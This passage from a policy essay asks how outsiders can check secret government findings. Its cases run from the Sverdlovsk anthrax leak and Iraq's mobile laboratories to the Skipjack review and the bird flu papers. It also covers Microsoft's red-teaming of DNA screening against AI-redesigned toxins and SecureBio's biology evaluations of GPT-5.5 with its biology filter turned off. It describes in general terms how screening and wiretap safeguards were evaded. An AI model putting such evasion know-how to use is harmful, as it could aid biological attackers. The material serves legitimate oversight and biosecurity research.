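Leaks from the White House made the accusation public almost at once, but not the evidence for it. The CIA asked Meselson to review some of that evidence, which few other outsiders saw. He was sceptical because much of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and because an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that spring had noticed nothing unusual.

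Meselson went to Moscow in 1986 to question Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak, and in April 1988 three Soviet medical officials presented their account to more than 200 American specialists. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, showed autopsy photographs, and traced the infection to a 29-ton batch of contaminated animal feed. Meselson judged this account plausible and called for an objective review of the American account. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988) reported on the first public meeting to the deputy director of central intelligence two days later. US intelligence officials followed the visit closely but still did not believe the Soviet explanation.

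An outsider in 1988 therefore had to weigh a secret accusation against the opinion of Meselson, a distinguished scientist who had seen part of the evidence and rejected it. With the rates used earlier, a second reviewer's disagreement would have reduced the accusation's probability from 33 to 6 per cent. Siding with Meselson would have been reasonable but wrong. His main new evidence had come from officials of the accused government, and the physicians' account was false. David Hoffman (2010) published internal documents in which Soviet leaders of the period debated how to cover up their illegal weapons programme.

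In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, privately told President Bush that an accident at a biological weapons site had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak, and he said much the same in public that May. Meselson then led a team to the city to investigate. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that autopsy evidence now showed the victims had inhaled the spores.

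Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) set out the rest of the evidence in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from a government list of the dead, drawn up to compensate their families, and compared it with gravestones and pathologists' notes. They interviewed relatives and survivors to learn where the victims had lived and worked.

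The team could place 66 patients on a map, and 60 of them had probably spent their days in early April in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Beyond the city, livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Weather records from the local airport, which the team got from an archive in Colorado, showed that the wind had blown along this line for most of Monday 2 April and seldom again that month. Several victims who neither lived nor worked in the strip had begun military reserve classes there that Monday.

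Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from the military site that day. They could show this without the secret American evidence, but only once the Russian government let them in, 13 years after the outbreak.

The team also corrected part of the American account. It found that people could fall ill up to 43 days after inhaling the spores, so one release was enough to explain deaths spread over nearly two months. US analysts had thought that inhaled anthrax alone could not explain that spread, so they supposed that some people had later eaten contaminated meat.

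The size of the release remained in dispute. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, which might be consistent with defensive research. American analysts insisted that the release amounted to pounds. The 1980 case for a treaty violation rested partly on this quantity. Yeltsin's admission and the testimony of Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, established the violation without relying on it. The programme was even larger than the United States had alleged. The agencies were right about the leak and the weapons, but their argument from the quantity may still have been wrong.

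### Iraq's mobile laboratories

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged in a classified estimate that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agents. Their public version omitted many of the phrases, such as "we judge", that had marked the conclusions as opinions. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that an eyewitness had described the plants, and cited three other sources.

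The eyewitness was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. The public did not know who he was, that German intelligence had not let American analysts question him, or that some officials who knew about the case doubted his story. The other sources offered much less confirmation than their number suggested, because analysts relied overwhelmingly on Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of the others a fabricator.

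After the invasion of Iraq, coalition forces found two suspicious trailers. On 28 May 2003 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency published a paper calling them the strongest evidence yet that Iraq had been hiding a biological weapons programme. Technical experts who had inspected the trailers had reported the day before that they were not for making weapons, but the government kept that report secret. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, concluded in 2004 that the trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen, probably for weather balloons. Curveball, the Iraqi defector who had described mobile weapons laboratories, later admitted that he had invented his story.

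Secrecy hid evidence that would have made the Sverdlovsk accusation more convincing, but in the Iraqi case it hid reasons for doubt. A Senate committee found in 2004 that even the classified estimate had overstated the intelligence behind it, so a reader with a security clearance who saw only the estimate would also have been misled. An outsider who hears a confident public claim should allow that its writers may have left out doubts.

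### Why these cases do not give an error rate

One of these three accusations was right, but three cases are too few to estimate how often such claims are right. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of correct claims could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. They are not a random sample, because they are well known only after years of argument, and an accusation that the other government quickly admitted would probably have attracted less attention. Claims that stayed classified are not counted at all.

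The count also would not give us a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases in which an agency raises the alarm. All three of these cases are alarms, so we would need to know how many strange outbreaks and defectors' stories American analysts examined and correctly dismissed. The share of alarms that are false can be much higher than the false-alarm rate. In the first worked example, two-thirds of the agency's announcements were false, but its false-alarm rate was 20 per cent.

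Tests of AI models also differ from intelligence about a foreign state. The leak at Sverdlovsk happened once, in a city closed to foreigners, and the government responsible seized the records and lied about the cause. An agency can run an open design tool repeatedly, and another laboratory can run an identical copy. The agency has no informants to protect in an ordinary laboratory test, though it may still have good reason to keep the method or the results secret.

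Repeating a test does not guarantee an independent check, because a second laboratory that uses the same faulty answer key will make the same mistakes. A test also measures only what a tool can do. Whether that ability would help a real attacker depends partly on what hostile groups want and already have, and the evidence for that may come from traditional intelligence, which cannot be repeated like a test.

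A testing agency can measure its own false-alarm rate, which intelligence analysts usually cannot do. It could include some tools that it has good reason to consider harmless, such as older programs that biologists have used for years, without telling the graders which ones they are. If the graders raised no alarms about 20 such tools, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. Supporting a claim of 2 per cent or less would take about 150 harmless tools with no alarms. The agency could publish these counts without describing any dangerous task. Outsiders would still have to trust officials to report the testers' findings honestly, but they would no longer have to guess at the false-alarm rate.

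## Review by independent scientists with security clearance

A government that will not publish its evidence can still show it to a few independent scientists with security clearances. They read the full classified finding and tell the public whether it is sound, much as some courts let cleared lawyers see secret evidence on behalf of people who cannot. Their endorsement adds little if they would have backed the agency whether or not it was right, so the public needs to know how they reached their conclusion. The United States has tried versions of this review at least three times, twice for cryptography and once for bird flu.

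### The Skipjack cipher

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and computer messages but let the police decrypt them with legal authorisation. The chip used a cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA had designed and classified as secret. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. Critics suspected the system also had a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let officials read messages without asking for the keys.

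To answer them, the president offered outside experts access to the cipher so that they could report on it publicly. Gomes (1993) reported in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* that NIST invited 11 people, who would have to get a security clearance and agree to discuss their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. If those six were the most suspicious of the government, the panel lost the reviewers whose approval would have been most convincing.

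The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. Sandia is effectively a government laboratory. AT&T had just announced a telephone device that used the Clipper chip, and Maher kept working on it during the review.

The NSA gave the panel a lot of access, according to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). Over three days in June, Skipjack's designer explained every feature of the cipher, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how dozens of people had tried to break it. The reviewers also examined the cipher themselves. Brickell specified a set of tests, which Denning refined and ran at the NSA with help from its programmers and suggestions from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer.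 Kent compared Skipjack with ciphers he already knew that protected classified information.

They published their report on 28 July, 37 days after their first meeting. They said that a full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so they had mainly reviewed the NSA's own evaluation and added several tests.

The panel first considered an attacker who tries every possible key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, while those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, were 56 bits, so the attacker would have 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years (24 halvings) before breaking Skipjack cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993. The reviewers also saw no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut.

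Finally, the reviewers concluded that Skipjack would protect messages just as well if everyone knew how it worked. The government kept the design secret because it contained techniques from ciphers that protected classified information, and because anyone who knew it could build compatible devices that gave the police no access. Knowing this helped outsiders understand the purpose of the secrecy.

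The panel left the rest of the system for a later report. Jim Bidzos had already complained that there were "a million other places" where someone could tamper with Clipper to intercept messages. His company sold a rival encryption product, so he had a commercial reason to say this, but he was right that the cipher was only one part of the system.

### The flaw outside the review

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a serious flaw in another part of the system, although he had no access to the classified details. As he recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the NSA gave him a computer card containing a newer version of the chip and agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

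Each chip sent an extra block of data with every encrypted message. The block contained the chip's serial number and a scrambled copy of the key for that conversation, which the police could unscramble with the keys the two agencies held. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a valid block. But it could check only a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the other data, because checking the serial number or the scrambled key required the sending chip's secrets.

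A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so someone could feed random blocks to the chip until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. Even computers of that time could do this easily. The user would get the full protection of Skipjack, and a police wiretap would pick up a useless block.

NIST (1994) replied that key escrow had still met its basic objective of giving people secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. That claim is hard to accept in the case of people who used Blaze's method to avoid wiretaps, although a criminal could avoid them more simply by not buying a Clipper device.

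Blaze's finding was consistent with the panel's. The panel had said that an eavesdropper could not break the cipher, and Blaze showed that someone could use the cipher while preventing the police from decrypting the messages. The reviewers had heard a briefing on the block of data that he defeated, but they had not yet reported on it. Anyone who heard in July 1993 that outside experts had approved Clipper would have misunderstood, because the experts had approved only the cipher.

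The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper, so other cryptographers could finally examine the cipher for themselves.

### The committee on cryptography policy

In November 1993 Congress asked for an independent study of the wider dispute. The National Research Council carried it out. The council is the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. Kenneth Dam, a law professor at the University of Chicago, led the committee of 16. Its members included Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA, and Hellman, who had suggested tests for Skipjack. Thirteen of the 16 got full clearances and received classified briefings. The Defense and Commerce departments paid for the study, and the law required defence agencies, including the NSA, to cooperate fully.

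The committee also held public sessions, including one at a conference on computers and privacy, and read nearly a hundred emails from people who answered its call for comments. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the committee members as surrogates for well-meaning people who feared that secrecy was hiding the worst. The members tried to ask the questions those people would have asked.

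The committee was responding to a position that Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, had set out in 1982. He wrote that the reasons for protecting information are often more sensitive than the information itself, and that public review of classified evidence is unworkable. Officials who defend secret test results today make much the same argument. The committee accepted that some secrets were legitimate, but it called the claim that critics would agree if they knew the secrets "essentially a plea for trust", which does not persuade people who already distrust the government.

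The committee admitted it could not tell whether an agency had held something back, but it had two reasons to think none had. Several members had worked with the agencies on classified matters before and heard nothing that conflicted with what they knew. The agencies also wanted to win the argument, which gave them a strong incentive to present their best evidence.

The second reason is only half convincing. An agency that wants to win will produce the evidence in its favour but may not disclose evidence against it, as American officials did not disclose their doubts about Iraq's mobile laboratories. A panel reviewing a design tool would have to ask specifically for the tests the tool failed and for any disagreement among the testers.

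The committee's 13 cleared members concluded that people could reasonably debate cryptography policy without classified information. The members had learned, for example, what certain countries' intelligence services were doing. An official drafting a policy towards one of those countries would need to know its name, but people debating policy in general needed to know only that some countries are friendly and others are not. The National Research Council published no secret version of the report and no classified annex. The committee also decided that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

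A similar committee on biology might not reach the same conclusion, though scientists who want public evidence might hope it would. Both sides in the cryptography debate knew that criminals and foreign governments could use encryption, and they mostly disagreed about how much that mattered compared with privacy and trade. Experts on biological design tools, however, disagree about whether the tools would help an attacker at all, so a classified test that answers that question could be central to the debate. A cleared committee could still tell the public whether a classified test answers it, which would be worth knowing even if the committee could say nothing else.

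### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu in late 2011. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. According to the National Academies, the board advised publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

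The following February, the World Health Organization brought experts together to discuss the work. The scientists presented unpublished data there, clarified some of their results and then revised their papers. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that the US health department reconvened the board so that its members could see the same information. In a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March, the members read the new versions, questioned both scientists, heard from flu and security experts, and received a classified briefing.

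The board then reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses appeared to be both. The majority also expected the data to help with monitoring outbreaks, but the minority doubted that existing monitoring could make much use of it.

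Outsiders could not tell how much the briefing had changed members' minds, because the board had received revised papers and unpublished data at the same time as the briefing. The board had also lost the option it originally wanted, which was for the government to pass the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. By the spring, the conclusion was that nobody could set up such a system quickly, if at all. A member who believed that health officials needed the details therefore had little choice but to vote for publishing them to everyone.

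NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* records that the health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* was to publish Fouchier's later.

### Michael Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, had voted for publishing Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's. In a letter that leaked in April 2012, he wrote that the agenda and the choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials had been more interested in getting the government out of a dilemma than in weighing the risks, though he did not allege a sinister motive.

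According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), Osterholm objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He also called the classified briefing one of the most "useless" he had ever heard. It did not cover careless scientists who might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories, or extremists who might release a virus to disrupt farming. Osterholm's own centre publishes CIDRAP News, but *Nature* also reported his letter, and Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also dissented, said that it made valid points.

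Amy Patterson, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) official Osterholm had written to, rejected the charge. She replied that there was "no 'right answer'" that officials wanted the board to reach, according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) gives more of her answer. She said she had circulated a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and found no comments from Osterholm, and that he had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself. She could not discuss the contents of the briefing, but said many members had told her it was "thorough and helpful".

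These accounts don't establish who was right about the briefing. Both people had inside knowledge, but secrecy rules prevented them from giving the details that might have settled the disagreement. Osterholm did have a good point about the arrangements, whatever the organisers intended. The board reported to the government through Patterson, and NIH had also funded the research, as its director noted in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012). The agency setting the agenda therefore had a stake in whether the work was published.

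### Conditions for a credible panel

The three reviews were set up quite differently:

| Review | Who arranged it | Own tests | Public disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack, 1993 | NIST chose whom to invite | Yes, at the NSA and with its staff | None in the joint report |
| Cryptography policy, 1996 | The National Research Council, at Congress's request | None; members heard briefings and testimony | None; the report was a consensus |
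| Bird flu papers, March 2012 | The health department, with NIH setting the agenda | None; members read the papers and questioned the scientists | The votes and both sides' reasons |

The cryptography policy committee had the best appointment process. An organisation outside the agencies formed it and deliberately included both people suspicious of the government and people who had worked for it. A sceptic has more reason to be persuaded when Hellman and a retired NSA official agree than when five people picked by NIST agree.

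The Skipjack panel did best on testing. Its members ran experiments that the NSA had not designed, though they did so on the NSA's premises and with its programmers. A panel that runs no tests of its own can catch a mistake only if the mistake shows up in the agency's paperwork, and a wrong answer key might look normal there.

The biosecurity board was the most open about disagreement. Outsiders could see from its vote of 12 to 6 that a third of the members who had seen the evidence thought one paper was dangerous, and they could read the published reasons. If the board had announced only that it favoured publication, they would have assumed that it was equally confident about both papers. But Osterholm had to rely on a leak to make his criticism of the briefing public. A panel should be able to publish its members' complaints about the process as well as their opinions on the evidence.

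A panel also has to tell the public what it did not examine. Brickell and colleagues did this well when they stated that their conclusions covered only the cipher and that they had relied heavily on the NSA's work. When SecureBio removes sensitive details from reports on its own model assessments, it says whether the missing material affects the conclusions, and it does not let developers remove results because they are unfavourable. A cleared panel could apply the same rules to the agency whose finding it reviews.

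### A panel on a biological design tool

Suppose an agency announces that a protein design tool exceeds the agency's secret threshold for concern. Thousands of people have already downloaded the tool. The government wants to restrict it, and its developers do not believe the finding.

The panel should review more than the agency's scores. If it may check only the scores, the government could truthfully say that independent scientists had confirmed its results, and many people would take this as support for the restriction. The Clipper panel's review left the same kind of gap. The panel should assess whether the tool did what the agency claims, whether that ability would help a plausible attacker, and whether the restriction would make much difference when so many people already have copies.

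The National Academies or a similar body could choose the members, and the agency could block a choice only by refusing that person a clearance. Finding people without a stake would be difficult, because the scientists who understand these tools best often build them, and some of the others work at laboratories that test models for the government. A panel could include a few of them if it published their interests and also included members without a stake, such as statisticians and virologists. It should also call its own witnesses and keep a list of requests the agency refused. Patterson and Osterholm disagreed even about whether he had suggested any experts to invite, and a written record would have settled that.

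Members would then need time with the tool. They could run it on their own tasks and use harmless older programs to check the agency's graders for false alarms. Blaze found his flaw by experimenting with the hardware, and any biologist could experiment with an open tool without a clearance. But trying to prove that a design tool is dangerous might endanger people, which Blaze's experiments did not, so there is a stronger case here for giving the work to a small, supervised group.

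Clearing reviewers can also take too long. The last member of the cryptography policy committee to receive clearance got it about five months after the first meeting. In that time, a newer version of a design tool might replace the one in dispute. The government could avoid most of this delay by clearing a standing group in advance and drawing a panel from it when a case came up.

When it finished, the panel might report that it had repeated the agency's test and run eight of its own. It might say that all seven members accepted the scores, and that five thought the task was a fair measure of danger while two did not. It could add that the agency had set its threshold before the test. An attacker could not learn from this how to misuse the tool. The developers still could not challenge the details, but they would know that the remaining dispute was about the task rather than the scores.

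### Scientists who cannot get a clearance

The NSA had marked Skipjack "not releasable to foreign nationals", which ruled foreign cryptographers out of the review. American clearances generally go only to citizens, so a panel reviewing a biological design tool would also exclude most foreign scientists. This matters more in biology because Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold in London, and many of the scientists who build design tools in American laboratories are not American. An American restriction could affect all of them, but they generally could not serve on the panel judging their work.

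The government can also impose restrictions by nationality suddenly. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using its Fable model, amid fears that people could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction but kept the right to reimpose it. After seeing this, foreign scientists may not be much reassured by a review panel they could never have joined.

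Allied governments could help by running parallel reviews. If the American agency shared its finding with Britain, UK AISI could assemble British scientists with security clearance to examine it. This would bring in different people and perhaps different assumptions, but it would still exclude scientists from countries outside the alliance, including China, which has a large biotechnology industry.

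Agencies could also avoid classification where the law allows it. Experts from several countries considered unpublished data at the World Health Organization's meeting on bird flu. Some of the biosecurity board's majority also feared that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed for their own health. An agency that has kept a test result private by choice can show it to a foreign scientist under a confidentiality agreement. It might classify only the intelligence about who could misuse the tool and let an international group examine the rest.

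### Licensed auditors

Recent proposals in the United States mostly favour outside auditors over panels of cleared scientists. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes a market of government-licensed private technical auditors, who would enforce biosecurity safeguards on the most advanced general-purpose models. The government would define the safety outcomes, and the auditors would use technical standards from NIST or CAISI.

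SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biological tests of any model that it buys or uses, and to offer some protection from lawsuits to developers who submit their models and fix any problems found. It also points to Virginia, where legislators in 2026 ordered a study of "independent verification organizations". Developers would volunteer for checks by these expert bodies and earn a seal of approval if they passed. SecureBio tests models itself and would probably gain work from such rules. It acknowledges that someone would still have to decide who may declare that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

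Six companies have already made a similar promise. In the accord they signed at the White House in September 2026, they pledged to work with an external auditor or evaluator. But according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest. A licence would not solve a problem that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, described to NPR. Mallen said it was hard to ensure that test results meant much outside the settings in which evaluators had tested a model.

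These auditors would check companies, but biologists who doubt a secret finding want someone to check the government. An auditor who needs a government licence and works to CAISI's standards is badly placed to tell the public that CAISI made a mistake. Many design tools also come from university laboratories that could not pay for an audit. In testimony to Congress, Pannu (2025) recommended giving CAISI the authority to define the narrow group of biological models that pose risks to society. That would make the restrictions better targeted, but also make an outside check on CAISI more important.

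Some people have asked for a check on the government's own assessments, but so far their requests have concerned cybersecurity. After the June 2026 order created a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, five Democratic senators wrote to ask the administration whether independent experts would help decide which models were national security risks, and how developers could appeal those decisions, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. A policy fellow introduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) is working on a plan to add independent assessment to the same scheme. In Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require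 independent audits and security testing of the most advanced systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

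## Publishing evidence without publishing the hazard

Cleared reviewers and auditors can only tell other scientists what they think of the evidence, but an agency can sometimes let those scientists check part of it themselves. It can run the test on something harmless, share sensitive data with researchers whose identity and purpose have been verified, or publish a model's scores without the questions. If it has to keep everything secret for now, it can at least make sure that nobody can alter the record undetected before it is released.

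### A weakness in DNA screening

The fullest example involving biological design tools comes from Microsoft. Companies that make DNA to order use software to look for the sequences of toxins and dangerous viruses. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer there, used open design tools to produce thousands of altered versions of one well-known toxin. They did this only on computers and made none of the proteins. Two large DNA suppliers then ran the versions through their screening software. Ticong (2025) reported in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that up to 100 per cent got through.

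Horvitz and Wittmann then put together a larger team. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested four screening tools on redesigned versions of 72 proteins, of which 62 were controlled toxins and ten came from viruses. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives the number of redesigned sequences as 76,080.

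A computer predicted the shape of each new protein. The team then scored how reliable each prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original. Versions that scored well on both were the most likely to work. Before the fix, some screening tools flagged hardly any of these versions, though others did better. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports 97 per cent detection after the fix. Wittmann and colleagues claim the improvement for versions more likely to work, so the 97 per cent probably does not cover all 76,080 versions.

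Several members of the team worked for companies that sell DNA or screening software. They were the people best placed to solve the problem, but their employers would also like to report that it was solved. Outsiders need to see the data to check whether the fix is as good as the team claims.

### From discovery to publication

The team borrowed its approach to secrecy from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually warns the people who can repair it before telling anyone else. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, asked whom the team could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that they could tell anyone who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since doing so would add little to the danger.

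On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two. The team then had to find out whether the fix worked for other proteins, and kept the project confidential for ten months. Around July 2024, it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries. A preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, appeared that December without some of the sensitive details. *Science* published the final paper in October 2025, with much of the missing information restored.

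The ten months had an obvious purpose, because an attacker could have used the flaw while suppliers were still repairing it. The 15 months between the warning to the industry and the *Science* paper are harder to justify that way. Wittmann said the team spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish and how. An agency could avoid much of this delay by settling its publication procedure before its first test.

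### Sharing data with approved researchers

The journal's reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld from its paper. Scientists who doubt a secret finding about a design tool would want the same kind of detail. The team's solution was managed access, which means giving sensitive material only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the material and handles requests for it.

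The team sorted the material into tiers by asking what each item would let an attacker do that public tools did not. The first tier has the redesigned sequences, the second adds a record of which ones the software flagged, and the third has the computer code. The team thought each tier would save an attacker more work than the one before. They also used this question to identify some details that were safe to publish.

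Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the data. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, said on the podcast that rejected applicants will get a list of reasons and can dispute them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the arrangement provides for releasing material once the risk has fallen, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently.

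A sceptical biologist would gain more from this arrangement than from a cleared panel's verdict, because she could examine the data herself. None of the conditions Microsoft describes requires a security clearance or a particular nationality. Real data also seems to persuade people. Alexanian recalled that scientists who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found the preprint much more convincing than other papers on AI and biosecurity, many of which contained little data. The team has since put the data from its follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), behind the same checks.

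Under the confidentiality terms, though, a critic who found a mistake might be able to announce it but not show it to anyone. A government that copied the arrangement could let approved users publish their conclusions and share the proof with one another, so a second scientist could confirm the mistake.

IBBIS is also not fully independent of the study, because Alexanian co-wrote the paper and Microsoft paid for the programme. For a disputed government finding, the data should go to an organisation that took no part in the test. Whoever holds the data, each approved user adds to the risk of a leak, and enforcing a confidentiality agreement would not get a leaked file back.

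*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies the same idea to the design tools themselves. NTI argues that managed access makes misuse less likely and gives a basis for overseeing how people use the tools. Managed access could also help with disputed findings, because a developer that already checks its users could admit scientists who want to repeat a government's test, without opening the tool to everyone.

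### Testing harmless proteins instead

A biologist with access to all of Microsoft's data still could not tell whether any of the redesigned toxins worked, because the team had never made them. A protein can have the right predicted shape and still not work. Making the toxins to test them would have been dangerous.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025), Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues used harmless proteins as stand-ins for hazardous ones. The NIST-led team had AI tools rewrite these proteins, then tested in the laboratory whether the new versions still did what the originals did. Because the proteins were safe, the team could offer them and its testing method to other laboratories as a benchmark.

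The tools could produce new versions of a protein with predicted shapes close to the original's, but these versions did not necessarily work. Ikonomova and colleagues concluded that the tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity and escaped screening. In another version of the abstract, they limit this conclusion to common tools in use in early 2024, when they began the study. Newer tools may do better. Some of the same researchers still cited the study as a preprint in July 2026, so it may not have passed peer review.

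Even so, the result makes Microsoft's original discovery look less alarming. An official who had heard only that every version of a toxin could get past a supplier might well have wanted to restrict design tools. The laboratory work gave the public reason to think an attacker would have much more trouble than that finding suggests. The second study is not an independent check, because Wittmann, Horvitz and a colleague from the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience worked on both. But they tested harmless proteins, so other laboratories can check the result themselves.

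### From a harmless protein to a dangerous one

Testers who use a harmless protein as a stand-in for a dangerous one have to assume that the two are about as hard to rewrite. They cannot check this directly without making the dangerous protein, and the assumption can be wrong for several reasons.

Proteins differ in how many changes they can take before they stop working. James Diggans of Twist said on the podcast that viral proteins tend to have several functions and tightly constrained structures, which is why the Microsoft team tested some alongside the toxins. A harmless enzyme with one function might be much easier to rewrite, so a test on it could exaggerate the danger from viral proteins. The enzyme might also be harder to rewrite than a simple toxin, so the test could understate the danger from that toxin.

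The tool's training data may also include thousands of relatives of the harmless protein but very few of the dangerous one. The first Evo model, for example, was trained without certain viral data, so tests on ordinary proteins could overstate its ability with viruses. If somebody later trained it on the missing data, the same tests might not reveal the change.

Finally, the laboratory may measure the wrong thing. A protein that works in a test tube may break down in the body. Testers might also count a toxin as a failure because it keeps only a tenth of its original activity, even though that could still be enough to hurt someone.

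Testers can learn something about these problems by trying a tool on several harmless proteins. If 4, 5 and 6 per cent of its designs succeed for three very different proteins, a similar rate for a fourth is a reasonable guess. Rates of 1, 5 and 40 per cent would vary too much to support a guess. An agency could publish all of these results and ask a cleared panel only whether the harmless proteins are a fair match for the dangerous one.

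The word "reliably" in the study's conclusion also matters because an attacker may need only one design that works. If one design in 50 works, someone who makes 100 of them has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. A small test could easily miss that success rate. If testers made 60 designs and none worked, the true rate could still be almost 5 per cent. Larger tests would reduce this uncertainty, but Ikonomova and colleagues warn that testing designs takes a lot of time, skill and money. An attacker would have to do much the same work using a dangerous protein, without a government laboratory.

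### Scores without the questions

A tester can also publish a model's results without revealing the tasks. SecureBio did this for two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it examined from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had turned off the filter that blocks biological content.

One of the tests had 322 questions on practical virology. SecureBio ran it at least ten times on the newer version, which scored an average of 52.0 per cent, give or take 0.3. The model refused none of the questions and outperformed every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio published all of this and a general description of the subject, but not the questions.

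Readers can do some checking with these numbers alone. The margin of 0.3 points presumably reflects how much the score varied when the model answered the same questions again. The margin for how the model would do on other questions of this kind is wider, between five and six points, because SecureBio's 322 questions are only a sample of those it could have written. The comparison with experts is also rough. SecureBio discloses that experts often answered only some of the questions, and on another of its tests, one expert answered just two.

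Refusals can also make a score misleading. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7 per cent on a test about human pathogens. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions but did better on those it answered. SecureBio gives both figures, so readers can see that the two scores are not really comparable. It also says that it did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards. Where it quotes an answer containing sensitive words, it replaces them with a general description.

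Readers cannot tell whether the answer key is right. Outsiders could check MMLU's answer key only because its questions were public. An agency could ask outside virologists to check 50 of its secret questions, chosen at random, and publish the number with faults. If they found five, the share of faulty questions in the whole test would probably be between 3 and 22 per cent. Scientists could learn a lot about the test's quality from this result without it giving an attacker anything useful.

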